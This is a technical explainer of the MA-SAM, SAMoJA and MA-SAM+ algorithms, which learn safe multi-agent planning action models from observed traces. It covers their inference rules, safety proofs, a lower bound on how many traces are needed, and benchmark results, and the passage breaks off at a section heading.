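Only Rule 3 becomes weaker, because it no longer determines the cause. Mordoch and colleagues gave an earlier version of these rules in 2022, without the restriction to relevant actions. In the shopping example, that version would leave three possible causes for each of the three new facts.

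MA-SAM relies heavily on Rule 2, which SAM did not need. In the second step of the shopping example, customer 3 buys item 4. If item 4 is not marked as browsed at the end of that step, then buying does not mark an item as browsed, so browsing must have marked item 1 in the first step.

### Resolving a clause

For each lifted literal, MA-SAM builds a CNF formula about which actions have that literal as an effect. Rule 3 adds clauses that list the possible causes of a change, and Rule 2 adds clauses that exclude a cause. Mordoch and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two abstract actions, a₁(?x, ?y, ?z) and a₂(?w, ?q), and a single fluent ℓ with two parameters. The traces contain two transitions, which need not be consecutive:

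| Transition | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | ℓ(o₁, o₂) before | ℓ(o₁, o₂) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁(o₁, o₃, o₂) | a₂(o₁, o₂) | false | true |
| 2 | a₁(o₁, o₃, o₂) | NO-OP | false | false |

MA-SAM first translates the objects back into parameters. In a₁, the objects o₁ and o₂ fill the parameters ?x and ?z, so the literal becomes ℓ(?x, ?z). In a₂ it becomes ℓ(?w, ?q). The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

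1. In transition 1, the literal was false beforehand. By Rule 1, ℓ(?x, ?z) is not a precondition of a₁, and ℓ(?w, ?q) is not a precondition of a₂.
2. The literal became true in the same transition, and both actions are relevant to it. Rule 3 adds the clause "ℓ(?x, ?z) is an effect of a₁ or ℓ(?w, ?q) is an effect of a₂".
3. In transition 2, the literal is still false after a₁. Rule 2 adds the clause "ℓ(?x, ?z) is not an effect of a₁".
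4. Unit propagation uses the clause from step 3 to strike the first alternative from the clause in step 2. What remains is "ℓ(?w, ?q) is an effect of a₂".

MA-SAM has now learned the effect of a₂ even though agent 2 never acted alone. The learned effect is lifted, so it also holds for objects that do not appear in the traces.

The paper lists no preconditions for either action because it tracks only the positive literal. But the negation ¬ℓ(o₁, o₂) was true before both transitions, so Rule 1 never deletes it. Strictly, the algorithm would keep ¬ℓ(?x, ?z) as a precondition of a₁ and ¬ℓ(?w, ?q) as a precondition of a₂, each until a trace showed that action being executed when the literal was already true.

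If a₁ had instead made the literal true in transition 2, MA-SAM could infer that a₁ has this effect, but a₂ might have it as well, since two simultaneous actions may produce the same literal. Proof that one action has an effect therefore doesn't determine whether the other has it, although proof that the first lacks the effect can. Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson (2019), in *Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects*, describe a stricter convention from PDDL 2.1, which forbids two actions from running together if one affects a fluent that the other affects or requires. Under that convention, proof that a₁ produced the literal would also show that a₂ lacks that effect.

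Simultaneous actions can also speed up learning. If four agents act at once and a literal is false afterwards, Rule 2 excludes it as an effect of every relevant action in that step. One such transition provides as much evidence about that literal as four transitions with one action each.

### When MA-SAM drops an action

After processing the traces, MA-SAM decides which actions a planner may use. An action is safe to apply if every literal that could concern it falls into at least one of these categories:

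- the literal is a known effect of the action;
- the literal is known not to be an effect of the action;
- the literal is among the action's learned preconditions.

The last category is harmless because the literal is already true before the action.

If any literal falls outside all three categories, MA-SAM removes the whole action from the model. From transition 1 alone, it would remove both a₁ and a₂. From the first step in the shop, it would remove the buying and browsing actions but keep the rating action, because no other customer's action could have caused the rating to appear.

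EPI-SAM passes similar unresolved clauses to a conformant planner. MA-SAM instead returns an ordinary action model for each agent, which any MA-PDDL planner can use. Such a model cannot express "this action or that one".

### Why the model is safe

As in SAM, Rule 1 never deletes a real precondition.

The learned effects are all real. Each Rule 3 clause contains at least one real cause of the change, and Rule 2 never excludes a real cause, because a literal is always true after an action that has it as an effect. If only one action remains in a clause, that action must be a real cause.

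The model of a usable action may still omit a real effect, but only if the literal is one of the action's preconditions. This follows from the definition of a safe action, because MA-SAM never rules out a real effect. The predicted state is still correct in this case, as in SAM.

This proves safety for each agent's model separately. Mordoch and colleagues show that a model of the whole team is safe exactly when every agent's model is safe, provided joint actions are well-defined. A planner can therefore combine actions that the agents never performed together in the traces.

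The planner must check that a new combination of actions is free of contradictions. It can do this using only the learned model, even though the model may lack some real effects. Suppose MA-SAM has seen open-door only on doors that were already open, so the model requires an open door and lists no effect. The real effects of open-door and another robot's close-door contradict each other. The planner still rejects this combination, because in the learned model the effect of close-door contradicts the precondition of open-door. The same holds for every missing effect, because each one is among the action's learned preconditions.

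### Running time

The running time of MA-SAM is at most proportional to

N_A · N_pb² · k · N_T,

where N_A is the number of lifted actions, k the number of agents and N_T the number of transitions. N_pb counts the literals written with an action's parameters, such as ℓ(?x, ?z). Going from two agents to eight with the same actions multiplies the bound by four, while doubling the number of these literals also multiplies it by four. The square arises because MA-SAM maintains a separate formula for each literal, and the number of clauses in a formula can itself grow with the number of literals.

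The linear dependence on the number of agents is possible because MA-SAM learns about individual actions. Eight agents with five actions each have 40 actions between them but almost 1.7 million joint actions, including those in which some agents do nothing. A fast algorithm can still need many traces, and in the worst case the number of traces that any safe learner needs grows exponentially with the number of agents.

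### Actions that always occur together

Suppose that a₁ and a₂ occur together in every trace, and that ℓ(o₁, o₂) is false before and true after each time. Every transition then produces the same clause, "a₁ or a₂ has this effect", and none of them excludes either action. MA-SAM removes both actions after one trace, and it still removes both after a million. A planner may not even use them together, although all the traces agree on what happens when it does. (MA-SAM+, the extended version of the algorithm, models such pairs as a unit.)

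SAM cannot fail in this way, because its model permits every step in the observed traces. The proof of the bound on the number of traces SAM needs depends on this property. MA-SAM's model can forbid a step however often it appears in the traces, so the proof does not apply to MA-SAM. Mordoch and colleagues therefore state that the number of traces MA-SAM needs may be unbounded.

Observing actions separately does not always reveal their effects. If a robot turns the key without any other action occurring only when the door is already open, and the door stays open, neither Rule 2 nor Rule 3 applies. MA-SAM needs a trace in which the key is turned and the door is closed afterwards, or one in which a closed door opens and no other action could have opened it. If the key and the button can both open the door, the first kind of trace never appears, so MA-SAM needs the second kind for each.

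MA-SAM returns its formulas along with the model, so a user can see which actions it could not separate. An operator who knows the agents could then record the missing case, for instance by having one robot press the button on a closed door while the other stands idle.

### How more data removed "stack"

With SAM, extra traces can only make the model more permissive. In Mordoch and colleagues' experiments, however, MA-SAM's model of the Blocks domain became less permissive when the number of transitions rose from 45 to 50, because the model no longer included the "stack" action.

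The event involves an artificial fluent, dummy-predicate, which the experimenters added because only one agent acted in 90% of the original Blocks transitions, making them a poor test for MA-SAM. They also added two actions without preconditions, one that makes the fluent true and one that makes it false, and inserted them into the traces at random. This reduced the share of transitions with a single acting agent to 10%. Since dummy-predicate mentions no objects, every action counts as relevant to it, including stack, which is actually unrelated to it.

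The action then disappeared as follows:

1. In the first 45 transitions, dummy-predicate was true every time an agent used stack. MA-SAM kept it as a precondition, which made stack safe to apply whenever dummy-predicate was true.
2. Among the next five transitions was one in which an agent used stack while the action that sets dummy-predicate took place. The fluent was false before this step and true after it.
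3. By Rule 1, dummy-predicate is not a precondition of stack, so MA-SAM deleted it from the list.
4. By Rule 3, at least one of the two actions makes dummy-predicate true. MA-SAM added a clause with both as alternatives.
5. The literal was now neither a precondition of stack nor a known effect, and nothing excluded it as an effect. MA-SAM removed stack from the model.

Step 3 is correct and brings the model closer to the truth. But when SAM deletes such a precondition, it always learns the corresponding effect, while MA-SAM may learn only that there are two candidates.

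To restore stack to the learned model, MA-SAM needs to observe a use of stack after which dummy-predicate is false. Stack would then return without the unnecessary precondition. A transition in which the other action sets dummy-predicate by itself would not be enough, because stack might have the same effect.

Similar dips occurred in two other domains. The next table shows the applicability rate, averaged over the actions and five repetitions. This rate is the share of steps the learned model permits in correct plans for the test problems. The SAM baseline ignores every step in which several agents act.

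| Domain | Transitions | MA-SAM | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 45 → 50 → 55 | 0.68 → 0.65 → 0.84 | 0.09 → 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Logistics | 50 → 55 → 60 | 0.93 → 0.86 → 0.96 | 0.05 → 0.15 → 0.20 |
| Satellite | 15 → 20 → 35 | 0.28 → 0.25 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.00 → 0.04 |

Even at its low points, MA-SAM permits far more of the correct steps than SAM does. Recovering from a dip took five more transitions in Blocks and Logistics and 15 in Satellite. The model is safe throughout, so a dip can keep the planner from finding some solutions but cannot make its plans fail. A user who adds recordings to a working system may therefore find that it no longer solves a problem it previously solved.

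### Keeping the ambiguous precondition

MA-SAM could avoid these dips by keeping a literal as a precondition, instead of dropping the action, when Rule 1 would delete the literal but it might still be an effect. The definition of a safe action allows this because it accepts any literal that is among the preconditions, whether or not the action needs it. In Blocks, stack would have remained available whenever dummy-predicate was true, just as it was after 45 transitions.

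This variant would be as safe as the published algorithm, because the learned preconditions would still include all the real ones and any effect missing from the model. PI-SAM takes the same precaution when a value is masked after an action. Mordoch and colleagues themselves proposed something close to it in 2022, replacing an ambiguous action with versions that exclude the ambiguity. MA-SAM+ also keeps uncertain literals as preconditions of its combined actions.

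The variant would also restore steady improvement. It would remove a literal from an action's preconditions only after the traces had shown that the action doesn't need the literal and had settled whether the action produces it. Later traces can't overturn either finding, so the preconditions could only shrink. Juba and colleagues proved that no safe learner can be less strict than SAM, but the same is not true of MA-SAM, because the variant permits everything MA-SAM permits and sometimes more.

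The change would not help with two actions that always occur together and always make the same literal true. Because that literal was false before every recorded use, its negation also remains a precondition, so each action would require the literal to be both true and false. If the literal was already true before the pair was used in some other traces, the planner could use the actions in that situation, but still not to make the literal true.

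## How many traces simultaneous actions require

When two actions always occur together, MA-SAM may be unable to use either, however many traces it has. Other safe learners can avoid this failure, but Mordoch and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of traces any safe learner needs grows exponentially with the number of agents that act at once, even if the agents never interfere with one another.

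### Three combinations do not settle the fourth

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Robot 1 can press a red or a green button, and robot 2 can pull a lever or step on a pedal. Both robots act in every step. The traces show three of the four combinations, and a lamp comes on each time. At least two models fit:

| Joint action | In the traces | Lamp if all four actions switch it on | Lamp if only the red button and the lever do |
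|---|---|---|---|
| red, lever | yes | on | on |
| red, pedal | yes | on | on |
| green, lever | yes | on | on |
| green, pedal | no | on | off |

In both models, the effects of a joint action are the union of the individual effects, so assuming that actions do not interfere rules out neither model. A safe learner therefore cannot rely on the combination of green and pedal to switch on the lamp. It could find out from one trace of that combination, or from a trace in which robot 1 presses the green button alone and the lamp comes on. Without such traces, the learner has to see the combinations one by one, and their number grows quickly with the size of the team.

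### The lower bound

The theorem uses these symbols:

- k is the number of agents.
- κ (kappa) is the largest number of agents that act in the same step.
- N_A is the number of actions each agent has.
- N_F is the number of fluents.
- C(k,κ) is the number of ways to choose κ agents out of k.
- ε and δ are the permitted failure rate and the permitted chance of exceeding it, as in SAM's bound.

For N_A ≥ 2, N_F ≥ 2·N_A·k, and ε and δ below 1/4, there are domains in which every safe learner needs on the order of

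(1/ε)(N_F · N_A^κ · C(k,κ) + ln(1/δ))

traces to be approximately complete. The product N_A^κ · C(k,κ) is the number of joint actions in which exactly κ agents act. For fixed κ, it grows polynomially with the number of agents. If all the agents may act at once, it grows exponentially.

### A domain designed to be hard

The proof constructs a domain in which every fluent is either a marker or a flag. Each action has its own marker, which only that action makes true, and every action makes all the flags true. Actions have no preconditions, and nothing makes a fluent false. With four agents, five actions per agent and 40 fluents, there are 20 markers and 20 flags.

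Every problem starts with all markers false and exactly one flag false. In a fraction 1 − 4ε of the problems, the goal is empty and all the agents are idle in the trace. In the others, κ agents and one action for each are chosen at random. The goal requires the markers of these actions to be true, all other markers to be false and every flag to be true. In the trace, the κ agents perform their actions in a single step.

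Anyone who knows the real model can solve such a problem immediately, but a learner must establish that the chosen actions will set the missing flag. It cannot use another action known to set the flag, because that action would also set its own marker, which no action can undo. Performing the chosen actions one after another does not help either, because their effects on the flag are just as uncertain.

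Suppose the traces contain no step with exactly this set of actions and this flag false beforehand. Then consider an alternative model in which none of the chosen actions sets the flag, while everything else is as in the real model. It fits all the traces:

- If the flag was false before a recorded joint action, that joint action was a different set of κ actions. It included at least one action from outside the chosen set, which sets the flag in the alternative model too.
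- If the flag was already true, both models predict that it stays true.

The problem has no solution in the alternative model. That model might be the real one, so a safe learner must not return a plan. It can solve a problem with a nonempty goal only if the traces contain that exact combination of actions and missing flag.

MA-SAM does even worse here for κ ≥ 2. It cannot identify which action set a flag, because a flag never stays false after an action.

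### Counting the combinations

Each trace with a nonempty goal shows one combination of a flag and a set of actions. For κ = 4, the example has 20 flags and 625 sets of actions, which make 12,500 equally likely combinations. Problems with nonempty goals make up a share 4ε of all problems, so a learner that fails on at most a share ε of all problems must solve at least three quarters of those with nonempty goals. To do so, it must have seen at least 9,375 different combinations.

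To turn this into a general bound, let N = N_F · N_A^κ · C(k,κ). At least half of the fluents are flags, so there are at least N/2 combinations, and the learner needs at least 3N/8 of them. Among N/(16ε) traces, the expected number with nonempty goals is N/4. By Markov's inequality, this number reaches 3N/8 with probability at most 2/3. The learner therefore sees too few combinations with probability at least 1/3, which exceeds the allowed failure probability δ.

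The term ln(1/δ) covers the possibility that all the traces happen to show idle agents. Combining the two requirements halves the constant, so the number of traces must exceed

(1/(32ε))(N_F · N_A^κ · C(k,κ) + ln(1/δ)).

The published proof reaches the same constant but contains some slips. For example, it gives the share of problems with nonempty goals as 4ε at the beginning and 8ε near the end. The count above supports the result for the values used here.

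With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, k = 4, N_A = 5 and N_F = 40, the bound gives:

| Agents acting at once (κ) | Joint actions with exactly κ agents | Traces needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 500 | 6,300 |
| 4 | 625 | 7,800 |

These figures are low even for the domain in the proof. The same combinations recur, so a learner would need about 43,000 traces on average to see 9,375 different combinations for κ = 4.

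Doubling the team to eight agents requires at least 80 fluents. The bound then rises to 17,500 traces if at most two agents act at once, and to 9.8 million if all eight do.

Lower-bound proofs often place all the difficulty in a small share of the problems, as here. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains a proof for non-quantum learners in which one uninformative example has probability 1 − 4ε and d informative ones share the remaining 4ε equally.

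### Why real domains are easier

The theorem describes a worst case, and its domain is extreme in several ways. One is that no agent ever acts alone when κ ≥ 2. If agents sometimes acted alone, the learner could observe each of the 20 actions with each of the 20 flags false. These 400 observations would be enough to determine every effect for any κ, compared with the 12,500 combinations required for κ = 4.

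The fluents in the proof also have no parameters, so every action is relevant to every flag, whereas parameters usually narrow down the possible causes of a change. Rule 2 can never exclude a cause with the flags, but it often can with real actions, because most of them have few effects.

Finally, the proof uses problems spread evenly over all the combinations, and traces of only one step. Real teams may have routines that involve far fewer combinations. If four agents used only 10 of their 625 full joint actions, there would be 200 combinations to see. A single longer trace can also show many combinations.

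The benchmarks that Mordoch and colleagues used are far from the worst case. They merged compatible steps of sequential plans into joint actions wherever they could. In the resulting traces for eight domains, 76% to 98% of the steps had only one agent acting, and no joint action combined more than two of the original actions. Even with the extra artificial actions, 65 transitions in Logistics were enough for MA-SAM to learn a model that permitted 99% of the correct steps.

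In the Rovers domain, the learned models still generally solved fewer test problems as the team grew from 2 to 16 agents, and they solved none with 16. This happened even though the share of steps with a single active agent fell only from 94% to 79%. It is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from learning, because a larger team also gives the planner more actions to choose from.

### SAMoJA: one action for every combination

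SAM over Joint Actions (SAMoJA) is a simple strategy that comes close to the lower bound. It treats each joint action as a single action and applies SAM to it, so it does not need to determine which agent caused a change. If one robot always turns a key while another presses a button, and the door opens, SAMoJA learns that the two actions together open the door. A planner can then use the pair, but not either action separately.

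SAMoJA is SAM with a longer list of actions, so SAM's guarantees also apply to it. Its models are safe, and its sample complexity is bounded, unlike MA-SAM's. Four agents with five actions each have 20 joint actions if only one agent may act at a time, 170 if at most two may, and 6⁴ − 1 = 1,295 if all four may. With 40 fluents, SAM's upper bounds for these three cases are 17,600, 149,000 and 1.14 million traces.

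These numbers are about 70 to 150 times the lower bound. Most of the difference comes from loose constants in the two proofs. The rest comes from SAMoJA's bound including joint actions of every size up to κ, while the lower bound includes only those of size κ. In the domain from the proof, SAMoJA can solve every combination it has seen, and no safe learner can solve one it hasn't seen, so no safe learner can do better there.

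Mordoch and colleagues nevertheless consider SAMoJA impractical, for three reasons:

1. It does not produce a model for each agent. Its output describes a single agent with many arms, so multi-agent planners cannot use it.
2. Its model can become too large for a planner. Ten agents with five actions each have about 60 million joint actions.
3. It cannot generalise to new combinations. If the traces show a₁ together with a₂, and a₁ alone, SAMoJA never allows a₂ alone, although MA-SAM can sometimes learn it.

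They left SAMoJA out of their experiments because of the last two faults. Its inability to generalise does no harm in the domain from the proof, where no safe generalisation exists. In ordinary domains it wastes data, because a team would have to demonstrate every combination of actions even after it was clear from the traces what each agent's actions do.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, known as the curse of multiagency, but learners with a different aim can sometimes avoid it. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) considers games in which each player guards against errors in the model of the environment. In earlier guarantees for this setting, the number of samples needed grows with the number of joint actions. Wang's algorithm replaces this factor with the largest number of actions that any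 one player has, which is 5 instead of 625 for four players with five actions each. However, the number of samples then grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

Wang's learner can sample any joint action, whereas a safe learner cannot choose what it observes. Wang's learner looks for an approximate equilibrium, a set of joint recommendations that no player can gain much by ignoring. It can find one without learning the effect of every joint action, but a safe learner may permit a step only if it can predict the result exactly.

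### One agent: SAM is optimal up to constants

With a single agent, k and κ are both 1, so C(k,κ) = 1 and N_A^κ = N_A. The lower bound becomes

(1/(32ε))(N_F · N_A + ln(1/δ)).

SAM's upper bound has the same form as the lower bound, with larger constants. So in the worst case, SAM needs at most a constant factor more traces than any other safe learner.

With one agent, each combination in the hard domain consists of one action and one missing flag. SAM keeps the flag as a precondition of the action until that pair appears in a trace, and each trace with a nonempty goal contains only one pair. Any safe learner must likewise observe most of the pairs, so the number of traces must grow with the number of actions times the number of fluents.

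The reference domain, with 5 actions and 10 fluents, just meets the theorem's conditions. The lower bound is about 17 traces and SAM's upper bound is about 1,130, but more careful counting narrows this gap. Five flags give 25 pairs, and a learner must see 19 of them, which takes about 85 traces on average. SAM's bound falls to about 580 when its proof leaves out the effects. The best possible guarantee for a domain of this size therefore lies between about 85 and 580 traces.

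For one agent, the theorem requires at least twice as many fluents as actions, but using fewer markers would relax this condition. Ten markers can distinguish 252 actions if each action sets a different group of five. The argument still works because any other action would set at least one marker that the goal requires to be false.

The 2017 bound by Stern and Juba contains an extra term that grows with |A| · log(|A|/δ), because its proof treats each action separately. Juba and colleagues removed that term in 2021 by counting whole models, and the lower bound shows that the form of their bound cannot be improved further.

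Closing such a gap took decades for learning in general. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) reviews the case of classifiers, which sort examples into two classes. The known lower bound had the form (1/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Part of that bound, (d − 1)/(32ε), has the same constant. The upper bounds remained higher by a logarithmic factor until Hanneke removed it with an algorithm that takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. SAM does not need this technique, because the logarithm of the number of possible action models is proportional to |A||F|, so counting the models gives an upper bound of the right form.

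## MA-SAM+: modelling groups of actions when attribution fails

If two actions always occur together and the traces cannot show which of them caused a change, MA-SAM removes both from its model. SAMoJA can still use the pair, but only because it treats every joint action as a separate action. Mordoch and colleagues designed MA-SAM+ as a compromise. It learns individual actions wherever MA-SAM can separate them, and models a group of actions as one macro-action where the cause of an effect is ambiguous.

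For the robots that always use the key and the button together, MA-SAM+ adds the macro-action "turn the key and press the button", which opens the door. A planner can then use the pair without knowing which of the two actions matters.

A macro-action in MA-SAM+ is a set of actions that agents perform at the same time, whereas elsewhere in planning a macro is a sequence of actions. The *Macro-FF* system, for example, learns useful sequences and lets the planner try each one as a single step.

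### From unresolved clauses to macro-actions

MA-SAM+ starts by running MA-SAM, which returns the usable actions, the learned preconditions of every action, and the clauses about possible causes. It then builds macro-actions in four steps:

1. **Find candidate groups.** If a clause mentions an action that MA-SAM removed, the actions in that clause form a candidate group. MA-SAM+ also adds every union of candidate groups.
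2. **Match parameters.** For each group, MA-SAM+ works out which parameters of the different actions must refer to the same object.
3. **Collect preconditions.** The macro-action starts with all the learned preconditions of its actions.
4. **Check every clause that mentions one of its actions.** If the group contains all the possible causes in the clause, and their parameters match, the literal is an effect of the macro-action. Otherwise the literal becomes a precondition.

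The unions in step 1 matter when one action appears in more than one ambiguous clause. For example, the key and the button might share a clause about the door, while the key and a lever share a clause about the lamp. Only the group of all three contains every possible cause in both clauses.

Step 2 prevents a mistake about objects. The traces prove that a door opens when one robot turns the key and another presses the button *at the same door*. If the robots work at different doors, either door might open, so a planner cannot rely on the result.

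To match the parameters, MA-SAM+ builds a binding graph. Each node is a parameter of one action, and an edge connects two nodes if some clause uses both to fill the same parameter of a fluent. Each connected component becomes one parameter of the macro-action. A parameter that no clause mentions stays separate.

### The two-action example

In the abstract example from the MA-SAM section, the actions a₁(?x, ?y, ?z) and a₂(?w, ?q) always occur together, with the objects (o₁, o₃, o₂) and (o₁, o₂) respectively. The literal ℓ(o₁, o₂) is false before each step and true after it. MA-SAM removes both actions and keeps the clause "ℓ(?x, ?z) is an effect of a₁ or ℓ(?w, ?q) is an effect of a₂".

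This clause makes {a₁, a₂} a candidate group. The first parameter of ℓ is ?x in a₁ and ?w in a₂, so the graph connects ?x with ?w. In the same way it connects ?z with ?q. The parameter ?y has no partner. The macro-action therefore has three parameters instead of five:

| Part of the macro-action | Content |
|---|---|
| actions | a₁(?p₁, ?p₂, ?p₃) and a₂(?p₁, ?p₃) |
| preconditions | ¬ℓ(?p₁, ?p₃) |
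| effects | ℓ(?p₁, ?p₃) |

The effect is certain because the group contains both possible causes. The precondition, which the paper again omits, remains because the literal was false before every recorded use. One trace is enough to learn this macro-action.

### When a literal stays uncertain

Mordoch and colleagues extend the example with a third action, a₃(?m). In one more transition, a₁ and a₃ occur together, and both ℓ and a new literal ℓ′(o₁) become true. Since a₃ has only one parameter, it is not relevant to ℓ, so a₁ must have made ℓ true. Either a₁ or a₃ could have caused ℓ′. MA-SAM+ now creates three macro-actions. The table leaves out the preconditions they inherit from the individual actions:

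| Group | Added preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | ℓ′(?p₁) | ℓ(?p₁, ?p₃) |
| a₁, a₃ | ℓ(?p₁, ?p₃) | ℓ(?p₁, ?p₃), ℓ′(?p₁) |
| a₁, a₂, a₃ | none | ℓ(?p₁, ?p₃), ℓ′(?p₁) |

The first macro-action shows why the rule in step 4 is safe. It is unknown whether a₁ makes ℓ′ true, so the planner may use the pair only where ℓ′ is already true and the answer makes no difference. The third group never occurs in the traces, but MA-SAM+ can still predict its result because it assumes that the effects of simultaneous actions add up.

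In the second macro-action, however, ℓ is both a precondition and an effect. The precondition comes from the old clause "a₁ or a₂ causes ℓ", because the group does not contain a₂. This precondition is unnecessary, since a₁ is known to make ℓ true.

This excess caution can make MA-SAM+ lose an ability it had. Suppose that after learning the macro-action for the key and the button, MA-SAM+ receives a trace in which the robots turn the key and pull a lever, and the door opens again. The new clause, "the key or the lever opens the door", includes the key, which is in the first pair, and the lever, which is not. Under the published rule, both pairs now require the door to be open already, so neither can open a closed door. Only the macro-action with all three actions can still open it, and that macro-action needs three robots.

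A small change to MA-SAM+ would prevent this by skipping the added precondition whenever another clause already guarantees that the group makes the literal true. The prediction would still be correct, because the literal is certain to be true afterwards.

The published pseudocode, read literally, also creates single-action groups when a removed action has some effect that is certain. The planner could then use that action alone wherever its uncertain effects already hold, much as in the cautious variant of MA-SAM described earlier. The paper's worked example lists no such group.

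MA-SAM+ is also limited by having only one macro-action per group. Suppose one robot connects machines A and B while a second robot inspects A, and A switches on. In another trace, the second robot inspects B instead, and B switches on. In both traces, the uninspected machine was already on. The inspected machine matches the first parameter of "connect" in one clause and the second parameter in the other. The binding graph therefore merges the parameter of "inspect" and both parameters of "connect" into one, which gives a macro-action that connects a machine to itself. The injective binding assumption excludes such an action. To represent both traces, MA-SAM+ would need two macro-actions for the same pair of actions, one for each matching.

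### Why the macro-actions are safe

A macro-action requires at least everything that its individual actions really require, so the agents can carry it out wherever the model allows it. To show that the model also predicts the next state correctly, Mordoch and colleagues distinguish three cases for each literal:

- If the literal is a precondition, it is already true, and an action that makes it true changes nothing.
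- If the literal is a listed effect, the group contains every possible cause from some clause, so at least one of its actions really has that effect.
- If the literal is neither, none of the actions has it as an effect. For each action, some trace shows the literal false beforehand. If it had become true, a clause would exist, and step 4 would have made the literal an effect or a precondition. It therefore stayed false, which rules out the effect.

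The last case depends on how a program simplifies the clauses. In the three-action example, the clause "a₁ or a₂ causes ℓ" is true because a₁ causes ℓ, and standard simplification deletes clauses that are already true. But this clause is the only record that a₂ might also cause ℓ. Without it, a macro-action that combines a₂ with another action could omit a real effect. The paper's example keeps the clause, and an implementation must do the same to be safe.

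### Running time

The running time of MA-SAM+ is at most proportional to N_A^k · k · N_pb² · N_T, with the same symbols as for MA-SAM. N_A^k replaces the factor N_A in MA-SAM's bound, so the new bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. For four agents and 20 actions, it is 8,000 times MA-SAM's bound.

The extra work depends on how many groups remain unresolved. If MA-SAM resolves every clause, there are no groups to consider. Ten unresolved groups can produce up to 1,023 unions. The pseudocode forms all of them, including those with more actions than agents, which no team could perform in one step. The stated bound counts only groups of up to k actions, so it holds only if the program discards the larger ones.

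### How the experiments produced simultaneous actions

Mordoch and colleagues tested MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ on seven of the 12 domains in the CoDMAP benchmark. They excluded the other five for practical reasons. In Zenotravel, for example, only one agent acted in each plan.

They added an eighth domain based on the video game Overcooked, in which two agents chop ingredients and deliver meals. It uses the kitchens from *Too many cooks* (2020), where all agents move at the same time.

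The planners that solved the training problems returned sequences in which only one agent acted at a time, as most multi-agent planners do. Even after the experimenters merged compatible actions, most steps had only one agent acting.

To create more steps with simultaneous actions, they added one of the artificial "dummy" actions, which set or unset dummy-predicate, to each step with probability 0.65. They also added dummy-predicate to the goals of some randomly chosen problems.

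The experiments used five-fold cross-validation. In each fold, 80% of a domain's problems provided training traces and 20% served as tests. The planner Fast Downward had 15 minutes for each test problem. After the experimenters replaced each macro-action in its plans with the individual actions in sequence, a separate program checked the plans against the real action model. The baseline was SAM, which ignored every step with more than one action.

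The next table shows the share of steps with a single action before and after adding the dummy actions, and the results for the largest number of transitions listed. Precision is the share of learned preconditions that are real, and applicability is again the share of correct steps that the model permits.

| Domain | Single-action steps, before → after | Transitions | Precision, MA-SAM | Applicability, MA-SAM | Applicability, SAM |
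|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 90% → 10% | 70 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Depots | 92% → 13% | 30 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Driverlog | 95% → 10% | 80 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Logistics | 76% → 12% | 100 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Rovers | 88% → 15% | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Satellite | 98% → 34% | 70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Sokoban | 77% → 29% | 95 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overcooked | 85% → 32% | 800 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

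Not all of the percentages fit the stated probability. Adding a dummy action to 65% of the steps should leave 27% to 34% with a single action. Satellite, Sokoban and Overcooked come close, but the lower figures in the other five domains would require a probability of 83% to 89%. The paper does not explain the difference.

### How many problems the models solved

The main measure was coverage, the share of test problems that the planner solved with the learned model. Both new algorithms had much higher coverage than SAM, which had zero coverage in Blocks, Satellite and Sokoban.

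MA-SAM+ did best overall, especially with little data. In Depots, after ten transitions, its coverage was 73% and MA-SAM's was 0%. Since the Depots dataset has 15 traces, 73% probably means 11 problems out of 15. The applicability rate of MA-SAM's model was rising quickly at that point, from 0.53 after ten transitions to 0.81 after 15. The paper reports precision and applicability only for MA-SAM and SAM, so coverage is the only evidence for MA-SAM+.

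Rovers was the hardest of the CoDMAP domains. Coverage stopped improving after about 350 transitions and stayed below 40% for both algorithms. The domain has 25 fluents, and its actions have up to six parameters, so each action starts with a very long list of possible preconditions. Almost every goal requires one of three actions that communicate data, each with five or six parameters. Mordoch and colleagues explain that these actions are difficult to learn because nearly all of their candidate preconditions are false.

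Coverage is low even though the model permits 86% of the correct steps, because a plan can be used only if the model permits all of its steps. If each step had an independent 86% chance of being permitted, a 20-step plan would be permitted in full only about 5% of the time. The planner can sometimes find another route, but not when the goal requires an action that the model doesn't permit.

### Why more data sometimes lowered coverage

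In Blocks, MA-SAM's coverage fell to 0% when it lost the "stack" action, because a planner needs that action to build a tower. This happened even though the average applicability rate barely changed. Coverage also dropped to 0% in Logistics after 55 transitions.

MA-SAM+ can reduce this problem by combining stack with the dummy action that makes dummy-predicate true. The planner can then stack a block as long as another agent performs the dummy action in the same step. However, MA-SAM+'s coverage also fell by 45% in Satellite between 20 and 30 transitions.

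Mordoch and colleagues also attribute such declines to additional macro-actions slowing the planner, which may then run out of time. Planners that use sequences of actions as macros have the same problem. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) explains that macros usually have more parameters than ordinary actions and therefore more instances, so the planner has more options to consider at every step. The question of whether the shortcuts justify these extra options is known as the utility problem.

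The dummy actions add unusually many action instances. Each has one parameter, which any object can fill, and the binding graph cannot match this parameter with anything because dummy-predicate has no parameters. In a problem with 20 objects, combining stack with a dummy action turns every instance of stack into 20 instances, all with the same result.

A planner like the one in *Macro-FF* (2011) can ignore unpromising macros without losing any solutions, because the original actions are still available. In MA-SAM+, ignoring a macro-action can lose solutions, because it may be the only way to use an action that MA-SAM removed. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023) describes a possible remedy: splitting an action with many parameters into several smaller ones. This can greatly reduce the number of instances, although the smaller actions sometimes need as many parameters as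 the original.

The unnecessary preconditions in the published rule could also contribute to the declines. The experiments do not separate these causes.

### Low precision with high applicability

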